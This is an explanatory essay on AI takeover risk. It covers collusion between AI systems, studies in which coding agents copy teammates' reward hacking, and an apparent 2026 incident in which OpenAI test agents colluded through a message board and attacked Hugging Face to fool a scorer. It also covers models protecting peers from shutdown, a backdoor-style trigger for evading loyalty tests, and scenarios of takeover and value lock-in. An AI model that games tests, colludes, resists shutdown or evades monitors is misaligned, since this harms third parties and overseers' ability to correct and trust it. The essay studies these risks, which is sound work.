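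Humans could also reward AI systems for exposing one another. In the threshold game, if reporting the plot were worth 0.6 to a system, joining would be the better choice only if the chance of success were above 92%. The nine copies have a 90% chance, so joining would no longer be worthwhile for them. Their similarity hurts the plot here too, because if one copy is inclined to report it, the others probably are as well. But a reward works only if AI systems believe that humans will listen and keep their word.

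The most developed case against collusion is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He revised it in 2025 as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler thinks people can get very advanced abilities from AI without building a single powerful agent, so he rejects the picture of weak humans facing a united group of brilliant machines. In his design, several AI models compete to propose plans, and humans choose between the plans with help from other models that look for faults. Specialised agents then carry out small pieces of the work within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor them and report to humans.

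Drexler compares the conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
| --- | --- |
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| The plan survives if some refuse | The plan fails if any refuse |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any system can talk to any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
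| Systems decide repeatedly and see what others did | Each decides once and sees little |
| All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He argues that developers have practical reasons to choose conditions that make it harder for AI systems to act together. For example, several different critics catch more mistakes than one, and a system doing a narrow task doesn't need to know much about the wider situation. He concludes that people could safely use systems they don't trust, even very capable ones, to work on AI safety.

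The usual reply is that systems much smarter than their designers would find unforeseen ways to cooperate if they all stood to gain. This assumes that each system has a stake in what happens after its task ends, which Drexler's design is meant to avoid. He argues convincingly that developers could build systems this way, but companies now run large numbers of copies of one model on long tasks, often with shared files and messages, which creates several of the conditions he warns against.

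### How AI systems behave in groups

AI systems can end up doing the same harmful thing for different reasons. One system may imitate what it has seen another do. Similar systems may share a habit because their developers trained them alike. Systems may also follow a joint strategy, in which each does its part toward a common aim because it expects the others to do theirs. Karnofsky's claim requires a joint strategy, although imitation and shared habits could leave humans with fewer defenders.

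AI agents can easily be led to imitate one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents wrote code for problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could report the fault or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

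Rejecting the cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

Each agent was trying to get its own code accepted, and they don't appear to have been plotting together. A message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without), but a warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A few honest AI systems might therefore do a lot to protect humans if they speak up early, before a cheat is accepted.

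Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and 14 of them used a single OpenAI model. The same weakness appeared in every other OpenAI model he tested and in two open models from other developers, which somewhat supports the idea that similar training produces similar faults. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

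AIs working in teams can also tend to leave problems to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Teams tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points,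 so more capable models were not consistently worse in teams.

Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or fix the harms they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help, but the teams did about as well as single agents when the manager wrote a safety document and put one programmer in charge of safety.

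This habit matters for the balance of power even though no agent in these teams was working against anybody. An AI system that notices another preparing an attack may decide that the problem is outside its task. Humans would then lose a defender, even if the attackers never recruited it.

The best evidence that AI agents don't cooperate easily comes from agents that serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In the computing-budget scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen,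 the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

Agents that can't share a computing budget don't seem ready to organise a secret war against humans, but much of their trouble came from lacking a leader. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader and told it to prioritise the most valuable work, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent, although the largest teams did not. Agents that chose their own leader might improve as much.

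*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, found that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI system from shutdown, against their instructions. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect but found that models were about as protective of a human colleague who might lose their job, so the behaviour does not look like loyalty to AI in particular. Potter has also said that "peer preservation" describes an outcome and not a motive, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

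### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. By mistake, many were given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

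The agents pursued this strategy together. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and investigators who followed 30 randomly chosen agents traced assignments for nine of them back to it. The agents developed rules for managing shared equipment, including a way to veto one another's plans. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the group. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached the group's milestones alone.

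The threshold game helps explain who took those risks. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, or that had already seen a forbidden answer and expected the scorer to disqualify them. These agents had little to lose by failing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

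The incident also fits the argument about copies. An estimated 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal OpenAI model, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026). But that model was unusually persistent, which alone might explain why so many of its copies kept looking for a way to cheat.

The attack is evidence against the hope that AI systems will expose each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, Axios reports, and none did. However, nobody had promised them a reward for reporting the attack, and OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking.

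The incident is good evidence against relying on isolation alone, but only weak evidence against Drexler's proposal as a whole. Limited communication is one of his protections against collusion, and it failed here because the agents found an unintended channel. OpenAI had not used his other main protection, a mixture of systems with different histories and conflicting aims. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and many were trying to beat the same scorer.

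The incident is even weaker evidence of AI systems uniting against humans. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and whenever they wrote about tampering with their own records, the aim was to trick the automated scorer, not people. Their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of their runs had ended, including those of its main coordinators, and after it had turned up little that would help them fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to sift the records, so they may have missed things. Both models in the attack belonged to OpenAI, so the incident offers little evidence about whether systems working for rival companies and governments would side with each other, which the balance-of-power objection depends on.

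## What defeat would mean and whether it is feasible

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win by numbers alone because training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies.

The inputs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses biological yardsticks such as the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI will need. Karnofsky supposes that such AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run:

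10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's approximately 5 billion working-age people. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

These estimates are from 2022, and they assume that running the AI takes a tenth as much computing as Cotra's central figure. Using her figure and changing nothing else would cut the total to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using all her central assumptions would raise the total, because human-level AI would then also take more computing to train.

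### The same sum with newer figures

The model Grok 4 had the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run one copy, that would support only about 160,000 copies for a year. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030.

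Companies also have many more chips than one training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, enough for 20 of Karnofsky's copies. In practice, chips run models at perhaps 5% to 30% of their peak speed, so these chips could run 6 million to 36 million copies if they did nothing else.

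Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) bases its estimate on the output of an actual model. GPT-5 generated roughly 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million.

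| Basis of the count | Copies or workers |
| --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's training run for 2036 | 300 million |
| Largest known training run, same running cost | 160,000 |
| All chips used by five developers at the end of 2025, same running cost | 6 million to 36 million |
| GPT-5's output, OpenAI alone, 2025 | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If its digital workforce grew from 7 million at that rate, it would pass 300 million in under three years, so the number of copies in Karnofsky's argument is plausible. His assumption that each copy can do anything a skilled remote worker can is weaker, since Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

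### What else a takeover would need

Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to prevent humans from switching off the computers, for example by recruiting human allies or hiding what the systems were doing, and could then build up enough strength to win. He admits this is speculative. He also thinks keeping the number of AI systems small wouldn't remove the danger, because one that escaped could copy itself onto computers elsewhere.

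Karnofsky's argument has a gap, though. Data centres need electricity, repairs and new chips, and people still do much of that work. AI systems that killed those people would soon struggle to keep running unless robots could take over. The AI systems could instead force people to keep working, which would still be a defeat in his sense. Whether a takeover that leaves no humans alive is feasible therefore depends on robots and factories as well as on the number of AI copies.

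This route also requires a great deal of coordination. Millions of copies would have to act together, and most of the AI systems that humans would use for defence would have to join them or not intervene.

In an older argument, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a system that vastly exceeds humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and research, including research on making itself more capable. It could become rich, develop new weapons and wait until it was almost certain to win. Such a system wouldn't need allies, but it would need a long lead over every other AI system. Some people doubt that extra intelligence brings so much power. Rob Wiblin pointed out in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) that they could still accept the argument from numbers.

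### Losing control without a fight

Humans could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

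Today voters can restrain companies, and customers can boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to weaken together, because companies that gain from AI could use their profits to influence politics and public opinion. Businesses that insisted on human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't.

The result might be *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

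None of this requires AI systems to coordinate, or even to want power. Each system could do exactly what its user asked, so evidence that AI systems are bad at conspiring is not reassuring here. But humans would have to let the process run for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. People losing their jobs could still vote for a while, and they might vote to slow AI down or tax its owners heavily. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why such efforts might fail, but they don't show that they would.

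Gradual disempowerment doesn't meet Karnofsky's definition of defeat, so it isn't part of the six-step chain. But it could still put AI systems in charge of the long-run future.

### Whether AI systems would fight or bargain

Conflicting goals don't have to lead to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model in which two sides, A and B, divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability *p*, A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and a fifth of the pot lost, each side expects 0.4. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both, so they ought to make a deal. Goldstein thinks the usual reasons why such deals fail would be especially strong between AI systems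 and humans.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI systems put their own chances at 80% and humans put theirs at 60%. The AI systems will insist on at least 0.64 and humans on at least 0.48, which adds up to 1.12, more than there is to divide. Goldstein considers such disagreements likely because nobody can turn an AI system's test scores into odds of winning a war, no such war has ever happened, and both sides would have reasons to bluff.

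A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 now and another later, and whoever wins a war now takes both, less a fifth. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 to them. If they wait, even a promise of the entire first pot may not be enough. The AI systems could later force them down to 0.08, what they could then expect from war, for a total of 1.08. A split of 1.3 for humans and 0.7 for the AI systems would be better for both sides than war, but the AI systems have no way to guarantee that they will honour it. (All these numbers are made up.)

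Some bargains would shift power. AI systems that accepted an off switch, for example, would have less leverage in the next negotiation. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a related danger. In its model, trust can last only if the AI expects fighting to leave it worse off, and if it expects humans to attack, fighting becomes more attractive.

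Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, but AI systems may have none. He does not think AI systems would need a government to fight, since loosely organised groups can fight civil wars. His model applies only while the two sides are roughly matched, because a side that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain.

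Critics of takeover scenarios reply that AI systems could get what they want more easily through work and trade. Systems that outperformed people at everything could become very rich legally, and a revolt would weaken the property rights that protect AI systems from each other. Barnett (2024) adds that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Similarly, rich countries don't seize the savings of retired people, even though retired people couldn't stop them by force.

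Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, answers that a peaceful bargain can still leave people worse off than they were before AI. In his model, if AI systems don't care about people, people can keep their old standard of living only if

*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

Here *x* is the share of resources people need for that standard, *θ* is the fraction of their full output that AI systems could produce without people, and *γ* is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of that full output. Suppose people need 5% of resources and can do no damage. If AI systems could produce 80% of their full output alone, they would give up as much as 20% to keep people's help. If they could produce 98% alone, they would give up at most 2%. People would then need to be able to destroy more than 3% of the AI systems' full output to keep their old standard.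 Comparative advantage guarantees only that people's work has some value, which may be too little to live on.

Mohseni concedes that people would keep what they have if AI systems had no use for it. But AI systems with open-ended goals would want land and energy, and could outbid people for them without a war. The comparison with retired people is also weak, because retired people can vote and younger people expect to grow old. Trade is a good reason to expect peace while AI systems need people, but a much weaker reason once they don't.

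### Whether AI systems that won would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers an AI that has taken over and is completely indifferent to people. He argues that it would use the energy in living things, and that Earth would freeze if it also captured the Sun's energy. The AI would have another reason to remove humans because they might build a rival superintelligence. People keep horses mainly because they like them, and Soares thinks that making an AI care about people in this way is very hard.

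Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, not 99%. He estimated that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. Sparing them would mainly delay its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year, because it would have to keep Earth habitable. With so little to lose, an AI with even a very faint preference for human survival would spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment.

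Christiano still thought 50% was reasonable, because AI systems might kill people for other reasons. Systems at war with each other might take whatever gave them a few days' advantage. Weak systems might need to kill many people to win, and others might want Earth for a particular purpose or dislike humans.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but expected it to build its own improved version of them. He also said he had not thought much about the question, because it mattered little compared with who would control the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

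Ryan Greenblatt's more detailed guess, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), is that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about half of all people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Of that 25%, 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion that makes Earth uninhabitable, and the rest from killing during the takeover and from AI systems that want people dead. He gives about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A reader who accepted his reasoning put the chance that they would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%, and nobody has good evidence for any of these figures.

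Mohseni's conclusion seems to contradict Christiano's. He finds that for people to stay as well off as before, highly capable AI systems with insatiable goals would have to be almost perfectly aligned with them. But the two assume very different costs. Suppose an AI could get 1,000 units of its own goal from all available resources, while people's former standard of living counts as 1 unit. If it gives human welfare a weight *α* and its own goal a weight 1 − *α*, it will leave people the share *x* they need only if *α* is at least

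1,000*x* ÷ (1,000*x* + 1)

The weight AI systems give to human interests must be about 99% if people need a tenth of all resources, but only about one in a million if they need a billionth. People would need a large share of the available resources while AI systems were confined to Earth, but a tiny share once those systems had spread through the galaxy. This suggests that the danger would be greatest early on, especially if several AI systems were competing for Earth.

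### Three outcomes of defeat

In the long run, a defeat in Karnofsky's sense could lead to any of these outcomes:

| Outcome | People alive at the time | Long-run resources under human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | All die | None |
| Survival without power | Live on whatever terms AI systems set | None |
| Survival with a small share | Could live well, perhaps better than today | Perhaps a billionth |

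For people alive at the time, the last outcome would be far better than extinction. But AI systems would control at least 99.9999999% of the resources. If the value of the future depends on what happens to most of those resources, the long-run stakes are almost the same in all three cases. Making AI systems care slightly about people could therefore save billions of lives in a takeover but would do little for the long-run future.

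Someone who thinks one flourishing human civilisation contains most of what matters would disagree, since a single planet might be enough for it. The value of the part that AI systems control is a separate question. Human survivors might also regain power one day, though probably not if the AI systems could keep their position.

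## How an outcome could be kept in place for millions of years or more

Governments have existed for only a few thousand years, and most have lasted no more than a few centuries. Any claim that the winners of a conflict this century could still be shaping the world in a million years therefore needs to explain how their influence could last so much longer. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, offers the most detailed explanation. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. The paper assumes that the founders of these institutions know how to give AI systems the goals they want, and it does not address whether misaligned AI systems could do the same after a takeover.

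### Why past regimes fell

Many regimes fell to outsiders. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. An institution that ruled the whole world would have no outsiders to conquer or weaken it.

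Rulers also age and die, and their successors often want something else. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god but Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. AI systems don't have to age. This may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

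New technology can change which values succeed. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. These changes would end at technological maturity, when people or AI systems have invented all major technologies. They might end sooner if one group were so far ahead that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.

Finally, people inside a country can overthrow its rulers, usually because soldiers or police join the revolt or refuse to stop it. A regime that used loyal AI systems as its soldiers and police would not need any human's support.

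Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that the failure of past regimes is weak evidence that future ones must fail too. That seems right, but it only removes an objection, and they still have to show that the new kind of institution would work.

### Storing values without losing them

An institution meant to follow its founders' values needs a record of them, but written records leave out a lot. The Bible still influences people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about genetic engineering. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes storing values in whole minds, which could answer questions about new situations. The mind might be a brain emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain) or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

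This would prevent values from changing between generations, but both kinds of mind have weaknesses. People care about their own happiness in particular, so copies of the same person could come into conflict. An AGI might have misunderstood the founders, and the institution would then preserve that misunderstanding.

A digital mind is a long string of 0s and 1s, and hardware faults occasionally flip one of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between one check and the next, independently of the others. A majority of three copies fails only if at least two go wrong:

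3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, at least three have to go wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 30 times less likely.

| Copies | Chance of failure in one period | Chance of failure within 1,000 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1% | over 99.99% |
| Three | 0.03% | 26% |
| Five | 0.001% | 1% |
| Five, plus a 0.1% chance each period of an event that ruins them all | 0.1% | 64% |

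The last row shows why the errors have to be independent. If a single event can ruin every copy, adding a thousand more copies won't bring the risk below 0.1% per period.

Small hardware faults are more or less independent, so keeping extra copies of data protects very well against them. In ordinary computer memory, each bit has roughly a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, so an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If a computer keeps five copies of every bit and corrects them daily, a petabyte (8 million billion bits) has about a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without an error.

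A fire or an earthquake can destroy many bits at once, so the institution would also need copies in different places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and repairs any failure within a day. The chance that all five fail on the same day is one in a million billion, or about 0.04% over a billion years. The data would then be safe from almost everything except worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks. All of this assumes that a working civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware.

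### Keeping AI systems loyal

The institution would also need AI systems whose goal is to follow the stored values. Nobody can reliably build such systems yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with no serious rivals would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. Human-level systems would be enough. The institution could also ban competing systems and spend as long as it liked studying its own. Its founders might also accept an AI that mostly shared their values if the alternative was handing power to successive generations of humans.

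Even an AI system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. Error correction protects a program from damage, but not from changes that happen when the program runs correctly. A system that runs a government has to keep learning facts and revising its habits of thought. If its values are mixed up with those habits, as human values seem to be, learning could change its values too. Its concepts could also stop fitting the world. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting humans might have to decide whether people who have replaced their brains with computers still count as human.

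The argument in Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) applies only if AGI with stable goals exists. The later paper also considers how an institution could keep its values even if individual AI systems sometimes drifted away from them.

One of its main proposals is that when a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original stored mind, explains the situation and asks for a decision. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also use fresh copies as ordinary workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a regime that continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model.

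There is some evidence that replacing an AI agent with a fresh copy helps undo bad influences. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the bad influence disappeared. But a reset only returns a system to its starting point, and about a third of the agents in these experiments cheated even without the bad example.

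After a million years, the fresh copy might also have to learn a great deal before it could understand the question, and whoever briefed it could influence the answer. The institution could start several copies, brief them in different ways and have them discuss the case. It would be a warning sign if their decisions depended on the order in which they had heard the arguments.

Some jobs need long experience, so the institution couldn't constantly reset every worker. Instead, it could have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a design while copies with much less time on the subject approved or rejected each step. Other systems could test the engineer's loyalty in simulated emergencies. If the testers were at least as capable as the engineer, they could probably make these simulations hard to tell from real life.

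A disloyal system could get past this kind of testing by planning to rebel only after it saw the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers would have no practical way to find them, so they could not simulate that situation. To catch such a system, they would need tools that showed what it was thinking. *AGI and Lock-in* judges it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay enough could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

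### When votes add little protection

AI systems could also vote on important decisions, which would remove drift that was effectively random. But the figures for three and five copies apply to voting only if the voters make mistakes independently, and current AI models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information the models provided, he used the formula

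effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

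Other tests have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Copies of one model would probably be worse. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that a large family of models with almost perfectly correlated errors contributes only about one effective vote. At a correlation of 0.99, a thousand copies are worth about 1.01 votes.

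A cautious institution might require more than a simple majority to change a law, such as eight votes out of nine. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to work out how many votes to require when wrongly approving something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. A high threshold would help if a few voters went wrong, but not if the same argument misled all of them.

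These studies test whether models get facts and judgments right, not whether they stay loyal. A shared mistake doesn't necessarily make an institution unstable, because if every fresh copy misreads a rule in the same way, the misreading could last as long as the institution. The threat to stability is something new, such as a philosophical argument that persuades every copy to abandon the original goal. The institution could reduce this risk by using voters with different designs, but it would then have to make sure that several kinds of AI all had the right values.

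As a last resort, an institution could stop its AI systems from thinking about dangerous subjects. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a sufficiently cautious institution could ban certain arguments, halt philosophy altogether or even stop all technological progress. If it stopped technological progress too early, though, it might never be able to leave Earth. According to the paper, institutions that kept thinking about philosophy might also all end up with similar values, in which case only those that refused to think about it could keep very different ones.

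### Keeping out rivals and surviving disasters

The paper's argument about rivals concerns a "dominant institution" with uncontested economic and military power. Loyal AI systems would do all the work the institution depended on, so humans couldn't bring it down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and it would have the resources to watch them closely.

At the extreme, an institution could assign each person an AI system to watch them around the clock. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. A hundredfold fall in price would bring this down to $7 trillion, and a world with AGI would probably be much richer than today's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that such thorough surveillance would be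 necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons powerful enough to threaten it and from escaping into space to found a rival civilisation.

They are least sure about cybersecurity. If every army and factory relied on similar software, one attack might disable all of them, just as one event in the table ruins all five copies. The institution might also have to ban AI systems more capable than its own, because its supervisors might not understand what those systems were doing.

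Natural disasters would threaten AI systems less than they threaten humans. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly because dust could block sunlight for years and kill crops. AI systems don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. In the next few billion years the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, so an institution that wanted to last longer would have to move to other stars. If it settled only a few nearby systems, messages between them would take a few years.

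An institution could also spread much further, with every expedition carrying its own error-corrected copy of the values. If two distant colonies later met, they could settle their differences by rules that both had carried from the start. (The economist Robin Hanson has a rival picture of space settlement, in which colonies vary and compete.)

Alien civilisations are the main exception to the argument about dominance, because they could be just as powerful or more so. *AGI and Lock-in* cites models that put the first encounter with aliens billions of years away, even assuming they are fairly common. The result of that encounter would depend on whether star systems were easier to attack or to defend.

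### How low the risk has to be

An institution's hazard rate is the chance per year that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. If this rate, *r*, stays constant, the chance of lasting *t* years is

S(*t*) = exp(−*rt*)

To have even odds of lasting a billion years, an institution can have only about a 7 in 10 billion chance of collapsing each year (ln 2 ÷ 1,000,000,000). A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any century would be extraordinarily stable by historical standards, but it would have even odds of falling within about 6,900 years.

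Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or about one in a million per year. At that rate, human civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years and practically no chance of surviving them for a billion. An AI civilisation would have to be over 1,400 times safer from them to have even odds of lasting a billion years.

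Nobody could confirm such a low hazard rate by observation. An institution's survival for its first 1,000 years would be good evidence against an annual rate of 1%, but would barely help distinguish an annual rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

The formula also requires a constant risk, but risks often change. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) studied how long emperors ruled before dying violently. A constant risk would have produced an exponential pattern, but a power law that changed at certain points fit better. An emperor's risk of violent death therefore seems to have depended on how long he had already ruled.

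Yearly risks add up over time, unlike doubts about whether a plan works at all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the institution's design has a hidden flaw that will destroy it within a million years, and a 70% chance that it has no flaw and will never fail. The institution then has a 70% chance of lasting a million years and the same chance of lasting a billion. Once hardware errors and natural disasters are under control, the main question is whether the designers have overlooked some source of drift.

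Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems could be kept loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability there, but they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if it had to. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They consider the case more robust for the weaker claim that such stability deserves a probability of at least 20%.

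All these judgments are about whether stability is feasible, not whether it will happen. The claim about millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. According to the paper, almost nobody might want to create an institution whose goal they couldn't change later. The paper also finds it plausible that the world's values would become stable without much deliberate effort.

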